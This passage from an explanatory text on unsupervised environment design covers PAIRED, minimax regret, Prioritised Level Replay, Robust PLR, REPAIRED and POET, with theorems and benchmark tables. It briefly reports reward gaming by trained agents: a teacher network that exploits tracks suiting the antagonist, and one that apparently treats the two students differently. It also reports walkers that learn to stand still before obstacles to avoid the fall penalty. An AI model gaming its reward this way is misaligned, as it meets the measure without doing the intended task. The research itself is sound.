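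*PAIRED*, a plain-language article by Jaques and Dennis (2021), makes this argument for an antagonist that plays perfectly and a protagonist that always scores zero. A real antagonist starts out as incompetent as the protagonist. This may also favour easy levels at first, since the teacher earns nothing from a maze that neither student can solve. With a perfect antagonist, the teacher earns more from a short maze than from a long one only if faster successes earn higher returns.

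### The rules of Laplace, Wald and Savage

Choosing a policy without knowing how likely each level is resembles an older problem in decision theory, called *decision under ignorance*. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied rules for such decisions by asking which axioms they satisfy. Dennis and colleagues take their terminology from a later version of that work and match each teacher to a rule:

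| Teacher | Decision rule | Proposed by | Policy it selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | Insufficient reason | Laplace | Highest average return, with all levels equally likely |
| Minimax adversary | Maximin | Wald | Highest return on its worst level |
| PAIRED | Minimax regret | Savage | Smallest regret on its highest-regret level |

Sinn (1980) credits minimax regret to Niehans (1948) as well as Savage (1951).

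Minimax regret selects a sensible policy in both earlier examples where the other rules went wrong. In the two-level example, it selects the policy that scores 100 and −1, whose regret is never above 1, over the policy that always scores 0, whose regret on the first level is 100. In the five-level example, it selects the reliable policy, which always scores 75, because that policy's largest regret is 25 and each of the others has a largest regret of 100.

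The connection extends to almost any rule for ranking policies. Dennis and colleagues define an *environment policy* as a function that assigns a distribution of levels to each student policy. Ranking each student policy by its average return on its own distribution gives a decision rule. For deterministic policies in a finite problem, this construction can reproduce any ranking that meets two conditions. A policy whose best return is below another's worst return must rank lower, and policies that get the same constant return on every level must rank equally. This works because a suitable distribution of levels can put a policy's average return anywhere between its worst and best.

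For minimax regret, the construction mixes the policy's highest-regret level with a baseline distribution, in proportions that depend on the size of the regret. PAIRED approximates this with a teacher that only searches for high-regret levels.

### When minimax regret leads to success

The first theorem in the paper gives conditions under which a minimax-regret policy succeeds on every level where success is possible:

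- Every return counts either as a success, between S_min and S_max, or as a failure, between F_min and F_max, and every success is better than every failure.
- The gap between the two classes, S_min − F_max, is larger than the range of returns within either class.
- At least one policy succeeds on every solvable level.

The proof shows that the policy in the third condition always has regret smaller than the gap. On a solvable level the policy succeeds, so its regret is at most S_max − S_min. On an unsolvable level every policy's return lies within the failure range, so this policy's regret is at most the width of that range. A policy that fails on a solvable level has regret at least as large as the gap there, so it can't minimize the maximum regret.

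The second condition is strict, and the reward in the paper's maze experiments doesn't meet it. Successes there earn between 0.1 and almost 1, a range of about 0.9, but the gap between the worst success and a failure is only 0.1. Suppose one policy solves a short maze quickly but fails in a long maze where the best return is 0.2. Another solves both but is slow in the short maze, where it earns 0.5 instead of 0.95. Their largest regrets are 0.2 and 0.45, so minimax regret selects the policy that fails in the long maze.

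Randomised policies cause a further problem. In the example with five levels, a policy could pick one of the five unreliable policies at random before each episode. Its expected score is 80 on every level, so its regret is 20, lower than the reliable policy's 25. Minimax regret would therefore select it, although it fails in a fifth of episodes. The theorem excludes this case because randomising allows expected scores between failure and success. But PPO trains randomised policies, so the exclusion matters in practice.

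### What holds at equilibrium

The second theorem concerns the game between the three networks. It assumes that the protagonist, the antagonist and the teacher are in a Nash equilibrium, where none of them can gain by changing strategy alone. It also assumes that the antagonist and the teacher are a *joint best response* to the protagonist, so that they couldn't increase the regret even by changing their strategies together. Under these assumptions, the protagonist plays a minimax-regret policy.

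To see why, treat the antagonist and the teacher as a single player. This player maximises regret and the protagonist minimises it, so the game is zero-sum. Let v be the regret at equilibrium. The combined player can choose any level and any antagonist, and at equilibrium no other choice would increase the regret, so v is the protagonist's largest regret on any level. If another policy had a largest regret below v, the protagonist could reduce the regret by switching to it, so the game would not be at equilibrium.

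Without a joint best response, the antagonist and the teacher can get stuck. Suppose both students play perfectly in the easy maze and fail in the hard one, and the teacher always picks the easy maze. The teacher gains nothing by switching to the hard maze, because the antagonist fails there too, and the antagonist gains nothing by learning to solve a maze the teacher never picks. This is a Nash equilibrium, even though the protagonist's true regret on the hard maze is 0.85.

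A weaker result holds without coordination. In any Nash equilibrium, the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. The protagonist could copy the antagonist's policy and bring the regret to zero, so the equilibrium regret can't be positive. If the antagonist did better on some other level, the teacher would switch to it. The guarantee is weak if the antagonist is weak, and neither result shows that training will reach an equilibrium.

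### Results on mazes, robots and web pages

Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with domain randomisation and with a minimax teacher that had the same design but no antagonist. PAIRED's mazes began with short paths and few blocks and became more complex during training. Its protagonist learned to solve longer mazes than students trained with the other two methods. Adding populations of teachers and students to the minimax method did not help much.

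They then tested the trained students on mazes that people had designed. Each method had five training runs, with ten attempts per run at each maze. The two hardest tests gave these success rates:

| Test maze | PAIRED | Minimax | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

The PAIRED students succeeded although the teacher had been given no information about what labyrinths look like. But there were only five runs, so the 40% success rate could mean that two runs always succeeded and three never did. The researchers also chose their settings using a different maze and labyrinth, so the type of test was not entirely new.

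Later results are less favourable to PAIRED. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) found that it performed about as well as domain randomisation in standard MiniGrid mazes. This fits Agents Lab's observation that well-tuned domain randomisation usually beats PAIRED.

The second experiment used the hopper, the simulated robot on which the minimax teacher's torques reduced the student's reward to zero. Under PAIRED the task stayed feasible, because the teacher gets no reward for torques that make both students fail. The PAIRED student was also more robust in tests with altered mass and friction.

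Both students received the same torques in this experiment, and the teacher saw only the time step. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, describes another attempt at continuous control, which failed. In that attempt, the teacher could change a joint's resistance during the episode. It appeared to distinguish between the two students, making the task harder for the protagonist and easier for the antagonist. The researchers never fully established how, but the students may have begun to visit different states, so that the current state revealed which of them was playing. This can't happen in the maze experiments, because the teacher finishes the level before either student moves.

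PAIRED has also worked outside games and robotics. In *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021), Gur, Jaques and colleagues used an improved version to generate practice websites, starting with few elements per page and gradually adding more. Jaques and Dennis report that the resulting agents succeeded on 75% of standard web-navigation tasks, four times the rate of the strongest competing curriculum.

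### Sparse rewards and slow adaptation

The teacher takes 52 actions to build a maze and receives a single reward at the end. A regret of 0.65 doesn't show which of the 50 blocks made the maze difficult, so the teacher has to learn this from many mazes. Both students also keep changing. A maze that once produced a regret of 0.65 may later produce 0.05, so what the teacher has learned goes out of date. Jiang and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that the teacher adapts slowly because it learns only through gradient updates.

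The teacher also needs some early successes to learn from. Dennis and colleagues tried a different design, in which the teacher moved through all 169 cells in order and chose whether to place the agent, the goal, a block or nothing in each one. The students then learned to solve mazes with an average path of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the usual design. They suggested that an untrained teacher of this kind builds too many impossible mazes. The placement rules may also have contributed, because placing the agent or the goal again moved it to the current cell. A teacher choosing at random would therefore usually leave both close together in the last few cells.

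### Problems with the antagonist

The accuracy of the regret estimate depends on how good the antagonist is. Gur and colleagues note that if the antagonist stops improving, the teacher can't keep training the protagonist. This can happen simply because both students train on the same levels. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, which introduces DEGen, a later learned teacher, tested PAIRED in mazes where the agent may need a key. Neither student could use the key at first, so the teacher had little incentive to build levels that required one. The protagonist then did extremely badly on test mazes that required it. This is much like the uncoordinated equilibrium described above, with the key in place of the hard maze.

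The opposite problem arises when the antagonist outperforms the student for incidental reasons. The teacher can then keep earning reward by proposing simple levels that happen to suit the antagonist, as it did in a car-racing simulator.

Dennis and colleagues anticipated some of these difficulties and tested two alternatives to a fixed antagonist. One used whichever of two students was currently doing better, and the other used the best student in a larger population. Both still solved some of the labyrinths and mazes but did worse than the original, possibly because a changing antagonist can't coordinate with the teacher as the second theorem requires.

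### Entropy bonuses and copying

In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues identified two main faults in PAIRED and tried to fix them. The teacher's choices often became too narrow before training was complete, so it kept building nearly empty mazes. In car racing, the protagonist fell behind the antagonist and never caught up.

To address the first fault, they gave both the teacher and the students an *entropy bonus*, an extra reward for varying their actions. A teacher that picks uniformly among 169 cells has an entropy of 7.4 bits per choice, and one that always picks the same cell has an entropy of 0. Dennis and colleagues had already found that an entropy bonus for the teacher worked best in their own transfer tests. The 2023 paper's baseline version of PAIRED had none, so part of the improvement came from restoring an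 earlier setting.

For the second fault, they used *behaviour cloning*, which trains one policy to imitate another. When the teacher finds a level that only the antagonist can solve, the antagonist can show the protagonist how to do it. The protagonist minimises

L = L_PPO + E[ D_KL(π_A ‖ π_P) ]

where L_PPO is PPO's usual loss and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the protagonist's action probabilities π_P are from the antagonist's π_A. If the antagonist turns right with probability 0.9 and the protagonist with probability 0.5, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. It falls to zero when the probabilities match. The average is over states that the protagonist itself visits, so the imitation uses on-policy data. In the two-way version, the antagonist copies the protagonist as well.

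The table shows the average success rate on 12 test mazes and the average return on 20 copies of Formula 1 tracks. The maze agents were trained on mazes with either 25 blocks or 0 to 60 blocks. The last row gives the leading method the paper used for comparison. Robust PLR is a version of Prioritised Level Replay, and ACCEL makes small edits to existing levels.

| Method | 25 blocks | 0–60 blocks | Car racing |
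|---|---|---|---|
| Original PAIRED | 24% | 21% | 26 |
| Entropy bonus | 45% | 52% | 498 |
| One-way copying | 18% | 49% | 129 |
| Two-way copying | 18% | 11% | 220 |
| Entropy bonus and one-way copying | 59% | 47% | 386 |
| Entropy bonus and two-way copying | 39% | 45% | 641 |
| Comparison method | 64% (Robust PLR) | 61% (ACCEL) | 531 (Robust PLR) |

The entropy bonus is the only single change that helped in all three settings, and it accounts for most of the gain. Copying helped in car racing, where one student had fallen far behind. But copying alone lowered the score with 25-block mazes, where the two students had similar returns during training and so had little to gain from imitation. A different combination was best in each column, so anyone using the method on a new problem would have to test several.

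The best version of PAIRED clearly beat Robust PLR in car racing and came close to the comparison methods in the mazes. These scores may be slightly too high, because Mediratta and colleagues chose their settings using three of the 12 test mazes and three of the 20 tracks.

They also tried replacing the teacher network with a search that doesn't learn to build levels. A random generator proposes levels, a buffer keeps those with high regret, and random edits produce new variants. The two students still supply the regret estimate. Students trained with this search alone solved 50% of the test mazes, about the same as with the teacher network and an entropy bonus. Adding one-way copying raised this to 79%, the highest score of any PAIRED variant, against 75% for ACCEL. ACCEL had scored 61% on the same mazes in the earlier comparison, so the four-point difference is probably not meaningful.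 On a simulated two-legged walker, the search with two-way copying and an entropy bonus worked better than ACCEL on pits and stumps, but worse on stairs and rough ground.

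## Prioritised Level Replay, which selects among random levels

Mediratta and colleagues replaced PAIRED's teacher network with a random generator and level buffer taken from Prioritised Level Replay (PLR). PLR draws levels at random, as domain randomisation does, rather than learning to build them. It keeps the levels where the student seems to have most left to learn and replays them. A later version, Robust PLR, has a guarantee similar to PAIRED's and clearly beat the original PAIRED in mazes and car racing, but its advantage over well-implemented random sampling is less certain.

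### Scoring and replaying levels

In *Prioritized Level Replay*, Jiang and colleagues assume only that the simulator can produce a level from an identifier, such as a random seed, and recreate it later. One episode goes as follows:

1. With a fixed probability, the *replay rate*, the algorithm picks a level from the buffer. Otherwise it draws a new one at random.
2. The student plays the level with its current policy, and PPO learns from the episode.
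3. The algorithm scores the level by the average size of the advantage estimates along the episode, S = (1/T) Σ_t |Â_t|.
4. It stores the score and the time of the visit. If the buffer is full, a new level replaces the stored level with the lowest replay probability, provided the new level scores higher.

In PPO, |Â_t| is also the error of the value function at step t, so this score is called *value loss*. Suppose a level lasts one step and returns 1 or 0, and the value function has correctly learned that the student succeeds with probability q. The average error is then 2q(1 − q), which is 0 if the student always fails or always succeeds, 0.18 if it succeeds 90% of the time and 0.5 if it succeeds half the time. PLR therefore favours levels that the student solves only sometimes. As the student masters these levels, their scores fall, and PLR shifts to harder levels that the student can now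 sometimes solve.

The probability of replaying level i combines its score with its *staleness*, the number of episodes since the last visit:

P(i) = (1 − ρ) · h(S_i)^{1/β} / Σ_j h(S_j)^{1/β} + ρ · (c − C_i) / Σ_j (c − C_j)

Here c is the current episode number and C_i is the episode in which the student last played level i. In the usual version, h(S_i) is 1 divided by the level's rank, so the top-scoring level gets 1, the next gets 1/2 and so on. A small β concentrates replay on the top ranks, and ρ sets the weight of staleness. For a buffer of three levels with β = 0.3 and ρ = 0.3, the values from the later maze experiments, the result is:

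| Score | Episodes since last visit | Score part | Staleness part | Replay probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 10 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| 0.20 | 40 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

The staleness term is needed because a level's score depends on the policy the student had when it last played that level, so the score can become outdated as the student learns. Without the term, the student might never replay a level that scored low early in training, even after becoming able to learn from it.

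Jiang and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games, with ten runs per game. The average test score was 28% higher with PLR than with uniform sampling, and the improvement was significant in 10 games. Combining PLR with UCB-DrAC, a method that alters the images the agent sees, raised the improvement to 76%, compared with 30% for UCB-DrAC alone. Replaying by score alone or by staleness alone did considerably worse than uniform sampling.

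In a MiniGrid task with keys, boxes and locked doors, PLR raised the test score from 0.53 to 0.85, according to Jiang's thesis. On a harder version, agents trained with PLR on 6,000 levels did better than agents trained on levels sampled uniformly from all roughly 4 billion possible levels. The replayed levels also became harder over time, although the algorithm had no information about difficulty.

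### Two estimates of regret

Value loss can be high where there is nothing to learn. If a coin toss decides the outcome of a level, no policy can average more than 0.5 and regret is zero, but the value loss stays at 0.5 however long the student trains. In the follow-up, *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang and colleagues warn that value loss can favour policies with highly variable returns. They propose two scores that are meant to be closer to regret:

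- *Positive value loss* is (1/T) Σ_t max(Â_t, 0). It counts only the steps after which the episode went better than the value function predicted.
- *Maximum Monte Carlo* (MaxMC) is (1/T) Σ_t (R_max − V(s_t)), where R_max is the highest return the student has ever achieved on that level.

Take an episode of three steps that ends at the goal with a reward of 0.8. Let γ = 1 and λ = 0.5, and suppose the student once got 0.9 on the same level.

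| Step | V(s_t) | δ_t | Â_t | max(Â_t, 0) | R_max − V(s_t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Average | | | | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Positive value loss is 0.2 and MaxMC is 0.4. If the student then passes through the same states again but misses the goal on the last step, the three advantage estimates become −0.3, 0 and −0.6, so positive value loss drops to 0, while MaxMC stays at 0.4. Positive value loss depends on what the current policy achieved on its latest visit, which makes it a heavily biased estimate of regret. MaxMC reduces this bias by using the student's best result so far.

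MaxMC cannot distinguish a hard level from an impossible one if the student has never solved it, because R_max is 0 in both cases. Neither score fixes the coin-toss problem. With an accurate value estimate of 0.5, positive value loss averages 0.25 on that level, and MaxMC is 0.5 after the first win. Evidence that these scores track true regret poorly partly motivated a later method, Sampling for Learnability.

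When rewards arrive throughout the episode, as in car racing, Jiang and colleagues compute MaxMC only at the first step, as R_max − V(s₀). V(s_t) estimates only the rewards still to come, so comparing it with the return of a whole episode would exaggerate the regret at later steps.

### Dual Curriculum Design

The follow-up places PLR and PAIRED in one framework, *Dual Curriculum Design*, in which a student has two teachers. A *generator* creates new levels, and a *curator* chooses among existing levels. PLR has a random generator and a curator, PAIRED has a learned generator and no curator, and domain randomisation has only a random generator.

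Suppose the curator supplies the level with probability p and the generator supplies it otherwise. If they choose θ₁ and θ₂, the student maximises

p · V^{θ₁}(π) + (1 − p) · V^{θ₂}(π)

Let U₁ and U₂ be the utilities of the curator and the generator, and let B be the largest difference between them. The main theorem takes a Nash equilibrium of this three-player game and merges the two teachers into one, which plays θ₁ with probability p and θ₂ otherwise. The student and the merged teacher are then in an *approximate* equilibrium of the ordinary game with a single teacher, which means that neither can gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy alone. The size of ε depends on what the single teacher wants:

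| Utility of the single teacher | ε |
|---|---|
| pU₁ + (1 − p)U₂ | 2Bp(1 − p) |
| U₁ (the curator's) | 2B(1 − p) |
| U₂ (the generator's) | 2Bp |

The two teachers don't affect each other, so each maximises its own utility. When p is close to 1, nearly all of the student's levels come from the curator, and the best policy for the mixture is nearly optimal for the curator's levels alone. The proof also assumes that the student's return differs by at most B between levels, although the theorem doesn't state this.

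In PLR, ideally, the curator maximises regret. Let R* be the smallest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve, and let all returns lie between B⁻ and B⁺. At equilibrium, the student's policy then satisfies

max_θ REGRET(π, θ) ≤ R* + 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p)

With returns between 0 and 1 and p = 0.95, the student's worst-case regret is within 0.1 of the lowest possible. With p = 0.5, the replay rate in the paper's main experiments, the bound guarantees nothing because the margin is 1, the full range of returns.

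The loss from random levels can be real, as an example from the paper shows. Here are its returns for p = 0.5:

| Policy | Level A | Level B | Each of thousands of other levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Partly A | 0.52 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Partly B | 0 | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Choosing at random between "Only A" and "Only B" has a worst-case regret of 0.5, the lowest possible. But suppose half the training levels are random and the curator alternates between A and B for the other half. This mixture then earns an average of about 0.25, because it earns almost nothing on random levels. Choosing at random between "Partly A" and "Partly B" earns an average of 0.26, so training favours it, even though its regret on A and B is 0.74.

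The bound becomes exact at p = 1, when every level the student learns from comes from the curator. The student should therefore not update its policy on uncurated random levels. It still has to play them so that the curator has levels to choose from.

### Robust PLR, line by line

*Robust PLR* puts this result into practice:

1. Give the policy random initial weights and create an empty buffer with room for K levels. K was 4,000 for mazes and 8,000 for car racing.
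2. Decide at random whether to replay a stored level or try a new one. In both experiments, the replay rate was 0.5.
3. For a new level, draw it from the random generator and let the student play it, but do not update the policy.
4. For a replay, choose a level from the buffer with the probability P(i) given earlier, let the student play it, and update the policy with PPO.
5. In either case, estimate the level's regret from the episode.
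6. Store the level, its score and the time, using the same replacement rule as PLR.
7. Go back to line 2.

Apart from the score, Robust PLR differs from PLR only in line 3, where PLR would update the policy. At a replay rate of 0.5, Robust PLR discards half of the data that PLR learns from. This can help because the discarded data comes from levels that were not selected for the student. Some of these levels are trivial or impossible, and training on the others tends to improve the average result on typical random levels, possibly at the expense of rare levels with high regret.

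The theorem doesn't show that discarding data will help in practice, because it assumes true regret, which the algorithm can only estimate, and describes an equilibrium that training may never reach. The agent also learns nothing from half of the simulation, which the method uses only to score levels.

### REPAIRED

Replay-Enhanced PAIRED, or *REPAIRED*, replaces the random generator with PAIRED's teacher network. The two students, the protagonist and the antagonist, each have their own level buffer. When the teacher builds a new level, both students play it without training on it, and the teacher learns from the difference between their returns. In a replay round, each student draws a level from its own buffer and trains on it.

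Both the generator and the curators now favour high-regret levels, so mixing their levels doesn't train the student towards a different goal. A second corollary shows that the protagonist has a minimax-regret policy at any Nash equilibrium, whatever the replay rate. Replay should also compensate for the teacher's slow adaptation, because a useful level can be replayed from the buffer immediately.

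### Mazes with 25 blocks

Jiang and colleagues ran each method ten times, training students for 250 million steps on mazes with up to 25 blocks and testing them on eight kinds of new maze. The table gives average scores out of 1. The last column shows Robust PLR after 500 million steps, when it had made as many policy updates as PLR makes in 250 million.

| Test maze | Random levels | PAIRED | REPAIRED | PLR | Robust PLR | Robust PLR, 500 million |
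|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Sixteen rooms | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Average of all eight | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

PLR and Robust PLR both performed significantly better well before 250 million steps than PAIRED had after 3 billion in the original experiments of Dennis and colleagues. Students trained with Robust PLR learned to approximately follow the right-hand wall, a strategy that works in many mazes. Robust PLR outperformed PLR by a statistically significant margin after the same number of policy updates, but it needed twice as many simulator steps to make those updates.

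The number of blocks strongly affects this comparison. With 50 blocks, random levels did better than PAIRED, and after about 500 million steps, agents trained with random sampling or any of the replay methods succeeded in nearly all attempts on most test mazes. The researchers therefore based their main comparison on 25 blocks, where the methods differed more. They also note that Dennis and colleagues gave PAIRED's teacher 50 blocks but the random baseline only 25, which probably explains part of that baseline's failure in the original labyrinth tests.

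A later re-implementation found no clear advantage for replay. Coward, Beukman and Foerster (2024), in *JaxUED*, gave each method about 246 million simulator steps, again with ten runs. They report these average success rates:

| Maximum number of walls | Random levels | PLR | Robust PLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 25 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

In the 25-wall setting, the standard deviations are around 0.1, so the lead of random levels could be due to chance. But Robust PLR shows no gain over PLR in either setting. The random baseline may have done better because Coward and colleagues let its episodes continue into the next batch, so the student also learns from how they end. Replay methods typically run each level for a fixed number of steps and then move on, which can cut an episode short. *Craftax* (2024), which introduces a benchmark for open-ended reinforcement learning,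 likewise says that Robust PLR improves results only in some domains.

### Racing on 20 Formula One tracks

In the car-racing experiment, the teacher chooses up to 12 control points, and the simulator draws a smooth closed track through the region they define. The student receives a 96 × 96 pixel image of the road around the car and controls the steering, accelerator and brake. It earns 1,000 points for covering the whole track, divided evenly among the track's segments, and loses 0.1 points every time step.

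After 5 million training steps, Jiang and colleagues tested the students on copies of 20 Formula One tracks. These tracks are too complex for 12 control points, so none of them could have come up in training. Each method had ten runs, with ten attempts per track:

| Method | Average return |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | 19 |
| REPAIRED | 293 |
| Random levels | 341 |
| PLR | 408 |
| Robust PLR | 534 |

Here Robust PLR significantly outperformed PLR (p < 0.001) with the same number of simulator steps and half as many gradient updates. It had the highest average of the five methods on every track, although it led PLR by only one point on the Dutch track. This is the strongest evidence for training on less data. As in the mazes, the researchers had used three of the test tracks to choose their settings.

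For comparison, they also tested AttentionAgent, an existing car-racing agent with a more elaborate network and 8.2 billion steps of training. It averaged 477 and beat Robust PLR on 10 of the 20 tracks, but its results ranged from 835 on the Monaco track to −192 on the American one. Robust PLR's averages ranged only from 228 to 712. This narrower range is consistent with a method designed to keep worst-case regret small, but the AttentionAgent result comes from a single trained agent.

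PAIRED got worse as training went on because its teacher exploited tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. The protagonist learned habits that worked badly even on easy tracks, so the teacher could earn its reward with ever simpler tracks. By the end, the protagonist could no longer drive successfully on the simulator's original tracks. REPAIRED prevented much of this decline but still did worse than training on random levels.

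### What random search can find

Surprisingly, random search beats a network trained to produce high regret. Jiang and colleagues suggest that regret may have a *low effective dimensionality*, meaning that it depends mostly on a few of the environment parameters. Suppose a level has high regret whenever two parameters each fall in a particular tenth of their range. Then one random level in 100 has high regret, however many other parameters there are. If 12 parameters had to meet this condition, only one level in a trillion would have high regret.

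The researchers didn't test this explanation directly. Part of the gap may come from how they trained PAIRED, since the version with entropy bonuses and copying later outperformed Robust PLR on the same racing tracks.

PLR is also limited by its generator, because it can replay only levels that the generator has already produced. The maze experiments ran 32 simulators in parallel, in batches of 256 steps. If each simulator gets a new maze for every random batch, 250 million steps cover about half a million random mazes. In the 10 × 10 grid with 25 walls described earlier, fewer than one layout in 5,000 has a straight wall across the whole grid with a single gap. Half a million mazes would include up to about a hundred such layouts, and PLR could replay them many times. A layout with two such walls is rarer than one in 25 million, so the generator would probably never produce one.

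Newer results with four-legged robots also suggest that where levels come from can matter more than how they are selected. In tests at a quarter of full difficulty, Gilewicz and colleagues found that Robust PLR succeeded on 45.9% of levels with the Go1 robot, against 34.9% for random sampling from the same terrain. With the Barkour robot, the figures were 33.5% and 20.9%. But random sampling restricted to easy terrain, which uses no buffer or scores, was among the top methods for both robots at this difficulty. Robust PLR was not among the top methods in any of their tests.

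Other recent methods keep the replay loop but change one part of it. *PACE* (2026) scores a level by how much a trial update on it changes the student's network weights, which requires no extra episodes. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) use PLR's mixture of score and staleness to choose from their own buffers. ACCEL creates new levels by making small random edits to those already in the buffer.

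## POET and ACCEL, which evolve levels by small changes

A random generator starts every level from scratch, so it rarely produces levels with a complex structure. An evolutionary search can produce them because it builds new levels out of earlier ones. POET (2019) uses evolutionary search to train a separate agent for each level. ACCEL (2022) adds evolutionary search to the replay loop of Robust PLR and trains a single student.

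### Mutation, fitness and selection

An evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates and repeats three steps. *Mutation* copies a candidate and makes a small random change to the copy. A *fitness* function scores the copy. *Selection* keeps the high-scoring candidates as parents for the next round and drops the others.

Suppose a useful maze needs walls in ten particular cells of a 10 × 10 grid. A random generator that fills each cell with probability 1/4 puts walls in all ten about once in a million mazes. An evolutionary search could start from an empty grid, change one random cell at a time and keep a change only if it adds one of the ten walls. When k of the ten walls are missing, a mutation helps with probability k/100, so the search takes 100/10 + 100/9 + … + 100/1 ≈ 293 mutations on average.

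This works only if every added wall raises the fitness score. If a maze scores well only once all ten walls are in place, the intermediate mazes score no higher than the empty grid, so selection does not favor them.

### POET's pairs of terrains and walkers

In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) evolved obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. A neural network controls its four motors, using 24 measurements of the walker's body and the terrain. The walker earns reward for moving forward, loses a little for tilting or using its motors, and loses 100 points if it falls, which ends the episode. A terrain counts as solved when the walker reaches the far end with a score of at least 230.

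Eight numbers describe a terrain: the lower and upper limits for stump height, gap width and step height, plus the number of steps and the roughness of the ground. A random seed fixes the details. Mutation raises or lowers some of these numbers, for example by 0.2 for a stump height limit or 0.4 for a gap width limit.

POET begins with flat ground and an untrained walker. The walkers train continuously (step 4), and the other steps take place at intervals:

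1. Terrains whose own walker scores at least 200 can become parents. POET mutates them to produce up to 512 children, each with a copy of its parent's walker.
2. It discards every child on which that walker scores below 50 or above 300, because the terrain is probably too hard or too easy to learn from.
3. It ranks the remaining children by novelty, which is the average distance to the five most similar terrains, past or present. Starting with the most novel, it looks for the best available walker for each child, checks the range of 50 to 300 again and admits a limited number. If there are then more than 20 terrains, the oldest ones leave.
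4. Each walker trains on its own terrain.
5. POET tests the walkers on each other's terrains. If a visitor beats the resident walker, a copy of the visitor takes over.

None of these rules directly rewards difficulty. As the walkers improve, easy terrains fall outside the range and terrains that were once too hard enter it.

The training in step 4 uses *evolution strategies* (ES), which applies random variation to the weights w of the walker's network. POET makes 512 copies of the network, adds random noise ε_i to the weights of each, and plays an episode with every copy. It then moves the weights towards the copies that scored well:

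w ← w + α · (1/(nσ)) · Σ_i F(w + σε_i) · ε_i

F is the score of an episode, n is the number of copies, σ sets the size of the noise and α sets the size of the step. For a single weight and two copies, one with ε = 1 and a score of 120 and the other with ε = −1 and a score of 100, the sum is 120 − 100 = 20, so the weight goes up. ES needs only the final scores and no value function, so hundreds of processors can play episodes in parallel. Other training algorithms, such as PPO, could replace it.

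### Moving walkers between terrains

An example from the experiments shows why step 5 matters. The walker on flat ground had learned to move forward without fully standing up. At iteration 400, POET created a child of this terrain with small stumps and copied the walker into it. The copy often stumbled at first, but it learned to stand up and jump over the stumps, and at iteration 1,175 POET copied it back to the flat ground. After 3,000 iterations of training, the upright walker scored 349 there, compared with only 309 for the crouching walker without the transfer.

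Each run made about 19,000 attempts to replace a resident walker this way, and roughly half succeeded. To test whether transfer was necessary, Wang and colleagues also ran POET three times without it. They graded terrains by three thresholds: a maximum stump height of at least 2.4, a maximum gap width of at least 6 and roughness of at least 4.5. These are 1.2, 2 and 4.5 times the values in BipedalWalker Hardcore, a standard obstacle course. Terrains that meet all three thresholds are classed as "extremely challenging". POET solved some of these with transfer, but none without it.

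### Terrains that direct training could not solve

Wang and colleagues then used ES to train new walkers from scratch on terrains that POET had created and solved. They made five attempts on each terrain, each lasting up to 16,000 training steps. The best scores were 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on very rough ground and 13.6 on a course with high stumps, all far below the 230 needed to solve a terrain. The walkers had learned to stop in front of the obstacles, which avoids the penalty for falling. One stretched a foot down into the first wide gap and stood still until time ran out.

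A more demanding comparison gave the new walkers a curriculum that started on flat ground and raised the obstacles towards the target in small steps, moving on whenever the walker scored 200. This often solved targets that met one of the three thresholds but fell well short on those that met two or three, probably because a fixed sequence of terrains can miss a skill that the walker would have learned on some other terrain.

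The comparison favours POET in two ways. First, the targets were terrains that POET had already solved, and POET can't be directed towards a terrain chosen in advance. Second, the curriculum had only as many training steps as POET had spent on the target and its ancestors, which excludes the steps POET spent on branches that contributed nothing to the target. A full POET run took about ten days on 256 processor cores. So the experiment shows that direct training and a simple curriculum both fail on some terrains, but not that POET is an efficient way to solve any particular one.

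### What Enhanced POET generalised

The original novelty measure compares stump heights and gap widths, so it would have to be redesigned for any other simulator. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced it with a measure that compares how the walkers rank on each terrain. The algorithm runs all current and past walkers on a terrain, limits extreme scores, and converts the ranks to numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. Suppose three walkers get (0.5, 0, −0.5) on flat ground. If they rank in the same order on slightly rough ground, its distance from flat ground is 0, however different it looks. If their order is reversed on a terrain with stumps, the distance is √(1² + 0² + 1²) ≈ 1.41, so that terrain counts as a new kind of challenge.

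On the original terrains, this measure produced the same variety as the hand-designed one but needed 82% more training steps. In a separate test, a stricter transfer rule cut the number of training steps by about a fifth. The rule requires a visiting walker to beat the best of the resident's last five scores, both before and after a trial training step.

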